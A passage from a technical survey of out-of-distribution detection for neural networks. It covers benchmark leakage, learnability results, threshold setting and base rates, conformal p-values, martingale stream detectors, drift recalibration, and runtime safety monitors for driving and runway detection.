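A detector can also appear to fail because of a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a detector that switches off different attention heads in a transformer, records how the features respond and fits a Gaussian to the responses. Its AUROC on a collection of scanned documents was 0.326. Since this is below 0.5, the detector usually ranked the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the others.

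That was the correct response, because the "unfamiliar" class was memos, which were in both the network's training data and the detector's fitting set. Removing memos from both sets and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. The table also gives results for ordinary detectors on the network's features and for a linear classifier trained on labelled responses from both groups.

| Detector | Memos in training and fitting data | Memos removed |
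|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the responses | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours on the features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Labelled linear classifier | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row suggests a warning sign for benchmarks. A classifier trained with labels can easily pick out a class that was in the training data, but a detector that has learned to treat that class as familiar will not flag it. The proposed test marks a benchmark as suspect if the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and neither Mahalanobis distance nor nearest neighbours reaches 0.65.

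The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. These two datasets are hard to tell apart because many CIFAR-10 images resemble CIFAR-100 classes. The same pair was the only one flagged among 24 standard image benchmarks, so the usual practice of taking unfamiliar images from another dataset doesn't seem to introduce this leak. But the 52 controlled cases used only four trained networks, so the error rates are less certain than 52 cases would suggest.

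Test images can also be contaminated. According to the preprint, the work that introduced NINCO found that some popular OOD sets for ImageNet consisted mostly of images that contained ImageNet objects. NINCO's creators checked its images by hand to avoid this. If half the images in an OOD set are actually familiar, a detector that is at chance on those and perfect on the rest gets an AUROC of only 0.75.

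Correcting the document benchmark did not remove the advantage of labelled examples. Across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, the labelled classifier had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 and usually outperformed detectors without labels. "Decodable but not detectable" means that the features contain the information, but fitting a detector only to familiar data doesn't reveal which direction to use. The calculation with 512 features shows the same effect.

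The phrase exaggerates most of the results, though. The gap was almost zero for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for near-OOD data. It reached 0.29 only for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the labelled classifier scored 0.882 and the best detector without labels scored 0.595. In one setting, Mahalanobis distance beat the labelled classifier, 0.940 to 0.918. That is possible because the labelled classifier used the responses, while Mahalanobis distance used the original features. The gap therefore doesn't measure the value of labels alone. The preprint also retracts an earlier claim that the gap grows as unfamiliar data becomes more similar to familiar data.

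### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm trained only on familiar examples could guarantee success. They defined detection as learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the detectors it can choose from. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

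If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in all of them. The difficulty is clearest when the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose one kind of input is equally common in both. If 1% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, it is better to accept this kind, but if 99% are unfamiliar, it is better to reject it. The familiar training data is identical in both cases, so the algorithm can't tell which choice to make.

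Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the set of possible detectors has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability for ordinary classification, but not for detection, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples where unfamiliar data could lie. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the group's extended version of this work, proves similar limits for AUROC, so switching to that measure doesn't remove the problem.

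The positive results need restrictions on the data:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible detector can learn the task. This offers little practical comfort, since even CIFAR-sized images have about $10^{7398}$ possible combinations of pixel values.
- **Finitely many possible familiar distributions.** Detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. This result also assumes that the inputs are bounded.
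- **A known region of possible inputs.** Familiar and unfamiliar data together fill the region, and their combined density stays within fixed limits. Learnability then depends on further conditions, including in some cases the same requirement of a single good detector.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm works in every situation, but that detection is possible for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

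Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by allowing the necessary number of examples to depend on the data. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if a gap of known width separates the two, or if they don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

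When the width of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the algorithm accepts an input if a training example lies within that distance and rejects it otherwise. No unfamiliar input can be that close to a training example, and as the training set grows, the accepted region comes to include nearly all familiar inputs. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold, so the theorem gives conditions under which such a detector must eventually succeed.

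"Eventually" may be a very long time, because filling a 512-dimensional box whose sides are four times the width of the gap would take more than $10^{154}$ examples. Real features usually vary in far fewer directions, which is one reason detectors can work with ordinary training sets. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats differ, but their features overlap in the three-class network, so a nearest-neighbour detector on those features has no gap to use.

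## Turning a score into an alarm: thresholds, rare events and streams

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs and requires no threshold, but a deployed detector needs one to accept or flag each input as it arrives. Developers usually set this threshold using only familiar data. They score held-out images from the training source and pick the value that 95% of the scores fall at or below. With 1,000 images, this is the 950th-lowest score.

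FPR95 is computed at this threshold, which flags about one familiar input in twenty. The 5% is a convention for comparing detectors and isn't based on the needs of any application. The true rate will differ somewhat from 5% because the held-out images are only a sample. With 1,000 images it is usually between about 4% and 6.5%, and with 100 it can be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

A safety engineer might prefer to fix the detection rate instead, choosing a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this threshold depends on the score distribution of the new classes, which nobody has in advance. Substitute outliers don't solve the problem, because a threshold that catches 95% of house numbers may catch far fewer photographs of unknown animals, whose scores are closer to those of familiar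 images.

Dietterich describes a partial way round this that uses unlabelled data from the system in operation. Let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ be the shares of familiar inputs, of the unlabelled mixture and of unfamiliar inputs that score below some threshold. If a share $\alpha$ of the mixture is unfamiliar, then

$$F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and 95% of familiar inputs and 86% of the mixture score below the threshold. Then $F_a$ = (0.86 − 0.855)/0.1 = 0.05, so the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. If the mixture figure were 87% instead, the estimate of $F_a$ would be 15%. Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors, and the theorem Dietterich presents requires a number of examples proportional to $((2-\alpha)/\alpha)^2$. For a result within five percentage points of the target with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 316,000 examples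 when $\alpha$ is 10% and 3.5 billion when $\alpha$ is 0.1%. The method also requires a value for $\alpha$, which generally can't be determined from the data.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Among a million inputs, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
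| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real. On a camera that records 30 frames per second, the detector raises 1.5 false alarms a second, or about 5,400 an hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. For one false alarm an hour, it would have to fall to one frame in 108,000. A developer would need far more than 108,000 held-out frames to set that threshold reliably.

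This detector would score very well on a benchmark. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, catching 95% of unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. Suppose a stream contains 999,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Detector A scores 98% of the unfamiliar inputs above every familiar input and scores the other 2% like familiar inputs. Detector B scores every unfamiliar input above exactly 99% of the familiar inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. Detector A can catch 980 of the unfamiliar inputs with practically no false alarms. Detector B can't catch any without also flagging 9,990 familiar inputs, so at most about 9% of its alarms are real.

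Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, therefore also measure *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Precision depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test set. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, as in their CIFAR-10 test, the detector in the table would have a precision of 95%. A developer has to recalculate precision for the share of unfamiliar inputs expected in use.

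Henriksson and colleagues also measure how many inputs a detector must reject before the classifier's accuracy on the rest returns to its original level. In their CIFAR-10 example, which used the MSP, some errors remained even among the inputs with the lowest OOD scores, so a stricter threshold could not have removed them all.

### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 37 means little by itself. A *conformal p-value* converts it into a rank among the scores of $n$ held-out familiar inputs, the calibration set:

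$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, $p$ is 4/100 = 0.04. The smallest possible value is 1/100, which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for a familiar input, the chance that $p$ is at most $t$ is itself at most $t$. Flagging every input with $p \leq 0.05$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Whatever the network or the shape of the score distribution, the proof requires only that the calibration inputs and the new familiar input be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top four is 4%.

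The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score that ignores the image and returns a random number also gives valid p-values, although it detects nothing. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most inputs with a p-value of 0.04 are familiar, so the value doesn't mean that an input has a 4% chance of being familiar.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A developer whose calibration set happens to have low scores will see too many false alarms for as long as that set is in use. Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but catch fewer outliers.

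P-values can also be used to limit the share of alarms that are false, which the base-rate calculation shows to be so high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, usually called the *false discovery rate*, is at most $q$. The share in a single batch can be higher because this guarantee only covers the average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives bounds on the share itself.

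This protection makes rare outliers hard to detect. If a batch of 1,000 contains one unfamiliar input and $q$ is 0.1, that input needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged alone. This requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and the unfamiliar input must outscore all of them. With fewer, the procedure usually meets its guarantee by raising no alarm.

Combining p-values needs care because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also explains, they all come from the same calibration set. If that set has unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up the logarithms of p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. The rate approaches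 50% as the batch grows. A camera that keeps running with a fixed calibration set has this problem because its batch keeps growing.

### Adding up evidence over time

Successive frames can provide evidence that no single frame does. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accumulate it with a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. Theirs is a product of terms computed from the p-values:

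$$M = \prod_i \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon - 1},$$

where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, each p-value multiplies $M$ by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which is 5 for $p = 0.01$, 1 for $p = 0.25$ and 0.5 for $p = 1$. For a familiar input, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factor averages exactly 1. Cai and Koutsoukos average $M$ over all values of $\epsilon$ so that they don't have to choose one.

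*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes $M$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that small p-values will come up. On familiar data the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $M$ ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, however long the stream runs. Familiar data therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm set at $M = 100$, provided the p-values are valid and independent.

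Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors. The first uses deep SVDD, a one-class network that learns to map familiar images close to a fixed point. An image's score is the squared distance between its mapped position and that point. The detector computes $M$ over a sliding window of the last 5 to 20 frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of $M$ exceeds a threshold.

Their second detector has a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It reconstructs each frame several times, turns each reconstruction error into a p-value and combines these into one $M$ per frame. A running sum, known as CUSUM, then accumulates the results:

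$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_t - \delta).$$

The constant $\delta$ is subtracted at every step so that the sum stays near zero on familiar data, and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In practice $M_t$ stands for the logarithm of the martingale, because the martingale itself can become enormous. (The published formula uses the previous frame's value, which delays the alarm by one frame.) The same sum could follow the one-class detector. Here are five invented values, with $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 10$:

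| Frame | $M_t$ (logarithm) | $M_t - \delta$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 11, alarm |

The unusual second frame raises the sum to 3, but the ordinary third frame brings it back to zero. The last two frames are both unusual, and together they trigger the alarm.

The sum works if $M_t$ averages less than $\delta$ on familiar data and more than $\delta$ on unfamiliar data. With $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 60$, if unfamiliar frames average 12, the sum rises by about 6 per frame and passes the threshold after about ten frames. If they average 5, the sum never rises steadily, and the detector may miss the change however long it lasts. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets the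 threshold from the acceptable average time between false alarms, then measures the worst-case average delay.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to either of Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors, because their p-values aren't independent. Both detectors process consecutive video frames, which are nearly identical, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the resulting dependence for the one-class detector. The other detector also computes several p-values from reconstructions of the same frame. If a familiar frame is among the oddest 1%, ten reconstructions might all give p-values near 0.01, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ they would multiply $M$ by $5^{10}$, almost ten million. In one simulated drive, a speed-limit sign that the network reconstructed poorly raised this detector's statistic and affected the one-class detector less.

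The false-alarm rate therefore depends on tuning. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they needed simulated drives with unfamiliar weather to do this. Their detector raised few false alarms, with delays of about a second or less, but another kind of unfamiliar input could need different settings.

### One odd input or a changed stream

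Detectors for single inputs and detectors for streams suit different problems. Suppose every p-value in a stream is 0.2. None of them would set off a 5% threshold, but familiar data would almost never produce such a run. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, each p-value multiplies the martingale by 1.118, so it passes 100 after 42 inputs. But a single p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by only 16, and a few ordinary inputs cancel the increase. Catching a strange object that a car meets for half a second therefore requires an alarm on individual frames or a very short window, while detecting a slowly failing camera requires accumulating evidence over many frames.

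A martingale that never resets also becomes slow to react. On familiar data, a typical run shrinks, although rare large values keep the average at 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the logarithm falls by about 0.19 per input on average. If every p-value then drops to 0.01, a fresh martingale passes 100 after three inputs, but one that has already run on 1,000 familiar inputs needs about 120.

CUSUM avoids this by never falling below zero. Prinster and colleagues use a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums the martingale's growth from every possible starting time. With an alarm threshold of $c$, it guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ inputs. This is weaker than Ville's guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur. In one comparison they set the average to 20,000 inputs, which a camera at 30 frames per second reaches in 11 minutes.

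### When ordinary conditions change

Exchangeability fails when ordinary conditions change. A new camera, a different season or a new group of patients can raise the scores of inputs that the classifier still handles well, so a fixed threshold flags too many of them. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, measured this in the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Across 96 combinations of network and data, thresholds meant to flag 10% of familiar inputs flagged 19.4%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data. But the thresholds were set on training data, so part of the gap may arise because the detector fits that data more closely than new data. Setting the thresholds on held-out data would avoid this problem.

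Prinster and colleagues designed a method to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm only for severe ones. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale signals a change, a small classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The method uses the classifier's output to give calibration examples that resemble the new inputs more weight in the p-values.

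For example, suppose half of 100 calibration images show daylight and half dusk, and a new dusk image scores below only five of them, all dusk images. Ignoring the small correction for the new image itself, its p-value is 5/100 = 0.05. If 90% of the images in the stream are now dusk images, each dusk image in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018, and the p-value rises to 5 × 0.018 = 0.09, which makes the new image less unusual than the unweighted p-value suggested.

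They tested this on CIFAR-10 by making a growing share of the images too bright. A standard martingale raised an alarm when the brightening was slight and more than half of the images were unchanged, while the weighted one did not. The weighted one also raised no alarm at medium brightening with 40% of images unchanged, but it raised one at the strongest level with 30% unchanged.

The second martingale measures prediction errors, so it needs the correct answers, which a deployed system may receive late or never. On three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed, it raised an alarm sooner than a method that tracked the error rate directly, after 116 to 190 observations on average compared with 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theorem, which had omitted an assumption needed for the p-values to be independent. The correction doesn't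 affect the experiments.

### Recalibrating on the stream itself

A simpler response to drift is to recompute the threshold regularly from recent inputs, but if these include unfamiliar inputs, the threshold can rise too high to catch them. Suppose 10% of recent inputs are unfamiliar and all of them score higher than every familiar input. If the new threshold flags the top 5% of the stream, the detector accepts half of the unfamiliar inputs, even though its ranking is perfect.

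Balachandran proves that without labels some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Take 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are unfamiliar and have the same scores as the most unusual tenth of the 950 familiar ones. That tenth contains 95 inputs, so 145 inputs look alike. The same 1,000 scores could also come from a stream with no unfamiliar inputs, in which familiar data has simply become more variable. A detector that must flag at most 10% of familiar inputs in that second case can flag only 100 inputs. In the first case, it therefore catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unfamiliar ones. In general the limit is

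$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the permitted false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The limit applies to this worst case, and unfamiliar inputs with clearly higher scores are easier to catch.

Balachandran's recalibration method, CDC, accepts part of this loss. It estimates an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the stream and flags fewer inputs when that limit is higher. If the limit is 20%, at least 80% of the stream is familiar, so with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, CDC flags at most 8% of the stream. Even if every flagged input were familiar, this would be at most 0.08/0.8 = 10% of the familiar inputs. In the tests, CDC flagged 4.2% of familiar inputs on average and typically kept about two thirds of the detections that an ideally calibrated threshold would have made. The estimated limit is reliable only under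 an assumption about the scores of unfamiliar inputs that can't be verified from unlabelled data.

Some detectors also update the examples they compare inputs with. One type keeps a bank of presumed outliers and adds the highest-scoring share of each new batch. Even if a batch contains only familiar inputs, some of them enter the bank. Similar familiar inputs then look more like outliers, so more of them enter later. Balachandran found that the chance of a wrong addition is close to $a + b\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the bank that is already wrong. This share settles where $\rho = a + b\rho$, which gives $\rho = a/(1-b)$. The measured $b$ was about 0.95, so 20% of the bank would end up wrong if $a$ were 0.01, and all of it if $a$ were 0.05.

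In the tests, when unfamiliar inputs were few and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the inputs added to the bank as outliers were actually familiar. AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. The harm was greatest when unfamiliar inputs were rarest, because more batches then contained none. Judging every addition against a fixed set of familiar examples, rather than the changing bank, kept the share of wrong additions below about 11%. However, the updated bank still did not improve detection, so on these features a detector with no bank would have done as well. The fixed set can also become outdated, which did not happen in these tests because it came from the same data as the test inputs.

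Labels make it possible to tell harmless drift from an influx of unfamiliar inputs. In *ASAT* (2025), people label some inputs during use, and the method updates both the scoring function and the threshold from their answers. In tests with unchanging data, it kept the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted below 5%, while a fixed score and threshold accepted far more. When the kind of unfamiliar input changes, old labels become misleading, so the method can be set to use only recent ones. A shorter window lets it adapt faster but makes its estimates less certain. With 100 labelled unfamiliar inputs, an estimated miss rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for 2,000. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, collecting even 100 of them takes about 100,000 inputs, assuming the reviewers see every unfamiliar one.

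## Runtime monitors in driving, flight and other open-ended settings

An alarm makes a system safer only if the response to it is safer than carrying on. For example, an aircraft may land using a camera and a neural network, the perception model, that draws a box around the runway in each image. A *runtime monitor* computes a score from the image, the network's internal values or the box. A decision rule compares the score with a threshold, perhaps over several frames, to decide whether to raise the alarm. The alarm starts a fallback action, such as handing control to the crew or breaking off the approach.

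Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a monitor's effect with three shares of all images:

- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the model is right but the monitor rejects the image.

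Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 8 of those and 12 of the other 80. The safety gain is 8%, the residual hazard 12% and the availability cost 12%. If acting on a wrong prediction carries a risk $h$ and each fallback carries a risk $c$, the monitor removes $8h$ and adds $20c$. It therefore helps only if $c$ is less than $0.4h$. In general the condition is

$$\frac{c}{h} < \frac{\text{safety gain}}{\text{safety gain} + \text{availability cost}}.$$

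The right-hand side is the monitor's precision. This calculation doesn't account for some wrong predictions being more dangerous than others. Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does.

A safe fallback can be harder to design than the monitor. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, find that most studies cover only how to raise a warning, not how the system should respond. The usual response is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect model, but the system may have no other way to recognise a pedestrian. Handing control to a driver is dangerous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking is dangerous on a motorway.

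After an alarm, the system can sometimes repair the prediction. It can remove fog from the image, consult a backup sensor, or replace an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". The right repair depends on the cause of the alarm, since a cleaner image won't help a network name an object from a class it never learned.

### Wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They call the set of inputs that a model gets right its *scope*. A perfect monitor would accept every input in the scope and reject the rest. Two networks trained on the same images have different scopes, so they need different monitors, although the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

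Their example is a ResNet-34 that classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they brighten the images by a factor of two, accuracy falls to 80.4%. Suppose a stream contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and a detector flags exactly the brightened ones. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is a perfect 1. But it catches only 1,960 of the network's 2,590 errors, because the other 630 are on original images. More than 80% of its alarms are for images the network labelled correctly.

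To see how common this is, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 settings, combining two network architectures with 27 OOD sets, including new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Even with new classes, which the network can't classify correctly, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The median was lower still for altered images and attacks.

The 93% also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar inputs and only one input in 1,000 is from a new class, a perfect OOD detector catches less than 2% of the errors. A strong benchmark score can therefore overstate safety, because the benchmark ignores errors on familiar inputs and contains a far higher share of unfamiliar inputs than will occur in use.

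Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors, and the ranking changed depending on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training features in boxes and rejects any input whose features fall outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar inputs. For the other five monitors, they picked the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data, which a developer can't do in advance.

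The ResNet-34 misclassifies 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Excluding them when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. Precision fell slightly but still rounded to 68%.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs can still be useful even when the model gets them right. The 80.4% accuracy on brightened images is known only because those images have labels. In a new kind of weather, the error rate is unknown until someone checks the predictions, and test results from ordinary weather no longer support the claim that the system is safe. A monitor that detects the change gives a reason for caution before the first error. A correct prediction on one unfamiliar frame is also weak evidence that the next will be correct.

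These arguments support using unfamiliarity as a warning, but not as the measure of a monitor's success. Guérin and colleagues' measure is better because it counts the errors that reach the rest of the system. They recommend testing monitors on unfamiliar inputs too, which studies of error detection rarely do.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested both approaches together on runway detection, along with a third that checks the operating conditions. Each monitor uses different information:

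- **The conditions monitor** checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the range specified for a normal approach. Engineers call such a specification the *operational design domain*.
- **The image monitor** measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- **The behaviour monitor** encloses the network's last-layer values for correct training detections in boxes, and rejects an image whose values fall outside them.

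They reserve the term "OOD monitor" for the second of these. They class MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as behaviour monitors, because an unusual feature vector can come from an unfamiliar image or from an error the network makes on a familiar one. Their results for the image monitor therefore cover four simple image statistics, not the usual OOD scores.

The perception model was a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or drew a false box. The last column below is derived from the others.

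| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The conditions monitor has the highest safety gain of the three, but the behaviour monitor nearly matches it at less than half the cost. Together they reject about half the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another.

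In the last column, the three monitors reject 41% of all images, yet the error rate among the rest is still 17.7%. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, close to the 9.7% they achieved. The gains nearly add up, but this doesn't show that each monitor detects a different kind of danger, because monitors that rejected images at random would also overlap little.

A second experiment corrupted the images but left the position data unchanged, so the conditions monitor could not detect the corruption. The table gives the other two monitors' rejection rates, calculated from the published shares, for images the network got wrong and images it got right.

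| Corruption | Network wrong | Image monitor rejects (wrong / right) | Behaviour monitor rejects (wrong / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Severe brightening | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

When the image monitor detects fog, brightening or noise, it rejects nearly every image, including the 71% that the network handles correctly in severe fog. So many false alarms may be acceptable if such conditions are rare, as Dario and colleagues argue. With frosted blur, the monitor rejects few images and misses five in six of the network's errors.

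The behaviour monitor separates correct from incorrect outputs in fog but reverses them in noise. A plausible reason is that it checks the values behind each box the network predicts, so if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there may be no box to check.

Dario and colleagues suggest running the conditions and image monitors first, then the behaviour monitor on the images that remain. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct predictions to be used in a safety-critical system. The experiment used individual images from a dataset, so it doesn't show how a rejection would affect a landing.

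### Objects the detector never proposed

As the missing runway box shows, an OOD score can't be computed for an object without that object's feature vector or logits. In a two-stage object detector, one part of the network proposes regions and a classifier head labels them. If no region covers a pedestrian, the head receives no features for them, so changing the head's training loss or the OOD score makes no difference.

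Single-stage detectors such as YOLOv8 compute class scores at every position, and a standard image has 8,400 positions. Where the detector misses a person, the scores are low for every class, but they are also low at thousands of positions that contain only road or sky, so low confidence can't serve as an alarm.

A monitor can instead judge the whole image. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor called KGFP to predict whether the YOLOv8 detector has missed anyone. Two encoders turn the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, into vectors of 64 numbers. The safety score is the cosine between these vectors. Training pushes the vectors together when the detector has found every person in the image and apart when it has missed at least one.

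The KGFP tests used 2,693 photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and six sets of images with unusual styles or bad weather. The threshold allowed 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs and stayed the same for all the tests. For the images each monitor accepted, the table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found.

| Monitor | COCO | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unusual sets |
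|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| Labelled network on DINO features | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, nearest neighbours and ViM separate safe from unsafe images barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 54.3 and 53.3, compared with 92.9 for KGFP. Guérin and colleagues' argument implies this result, because a photograph with a half-hidden person can be entirely familiar. On sketches, where unfamiliarity and failure occur together, both detectors do better than KGFP.

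In Zimmermann and colleagues' results, YOLOv8's recall is 34.2% on the unusual images that KGFP accepts, so it still misses about two people in three. Their paper nevertheless concludes that KGFP reaches 85% recall on unusual images too.

KGFP was trained on examples of the detector's failures, whereas nearest neighbours and ViM were trained only on safe images. A fairer comparison replaces the cosine head with an ordinary learned classifier on the same combined features. That version reached 83.7% on COCO and the same 34.2% on the unusual sets, so the cosine head accounts for at most 0.8 points of the gain. The labels and the combined features matter far more. The tests don't include a monitor trained with labels on YOLOv8's features alone, so DINO's contribution is uncertain.

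Part of the gain may also come from recognising crowds. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, and the test images contain four people on average. If the detector found each person independently with a probability of 90%, it would miss somebody in 10% of images with one person and 65% of images with ten. A monitor that only rejected crowded scenes would therefore look useful, and none of the baselines does this.

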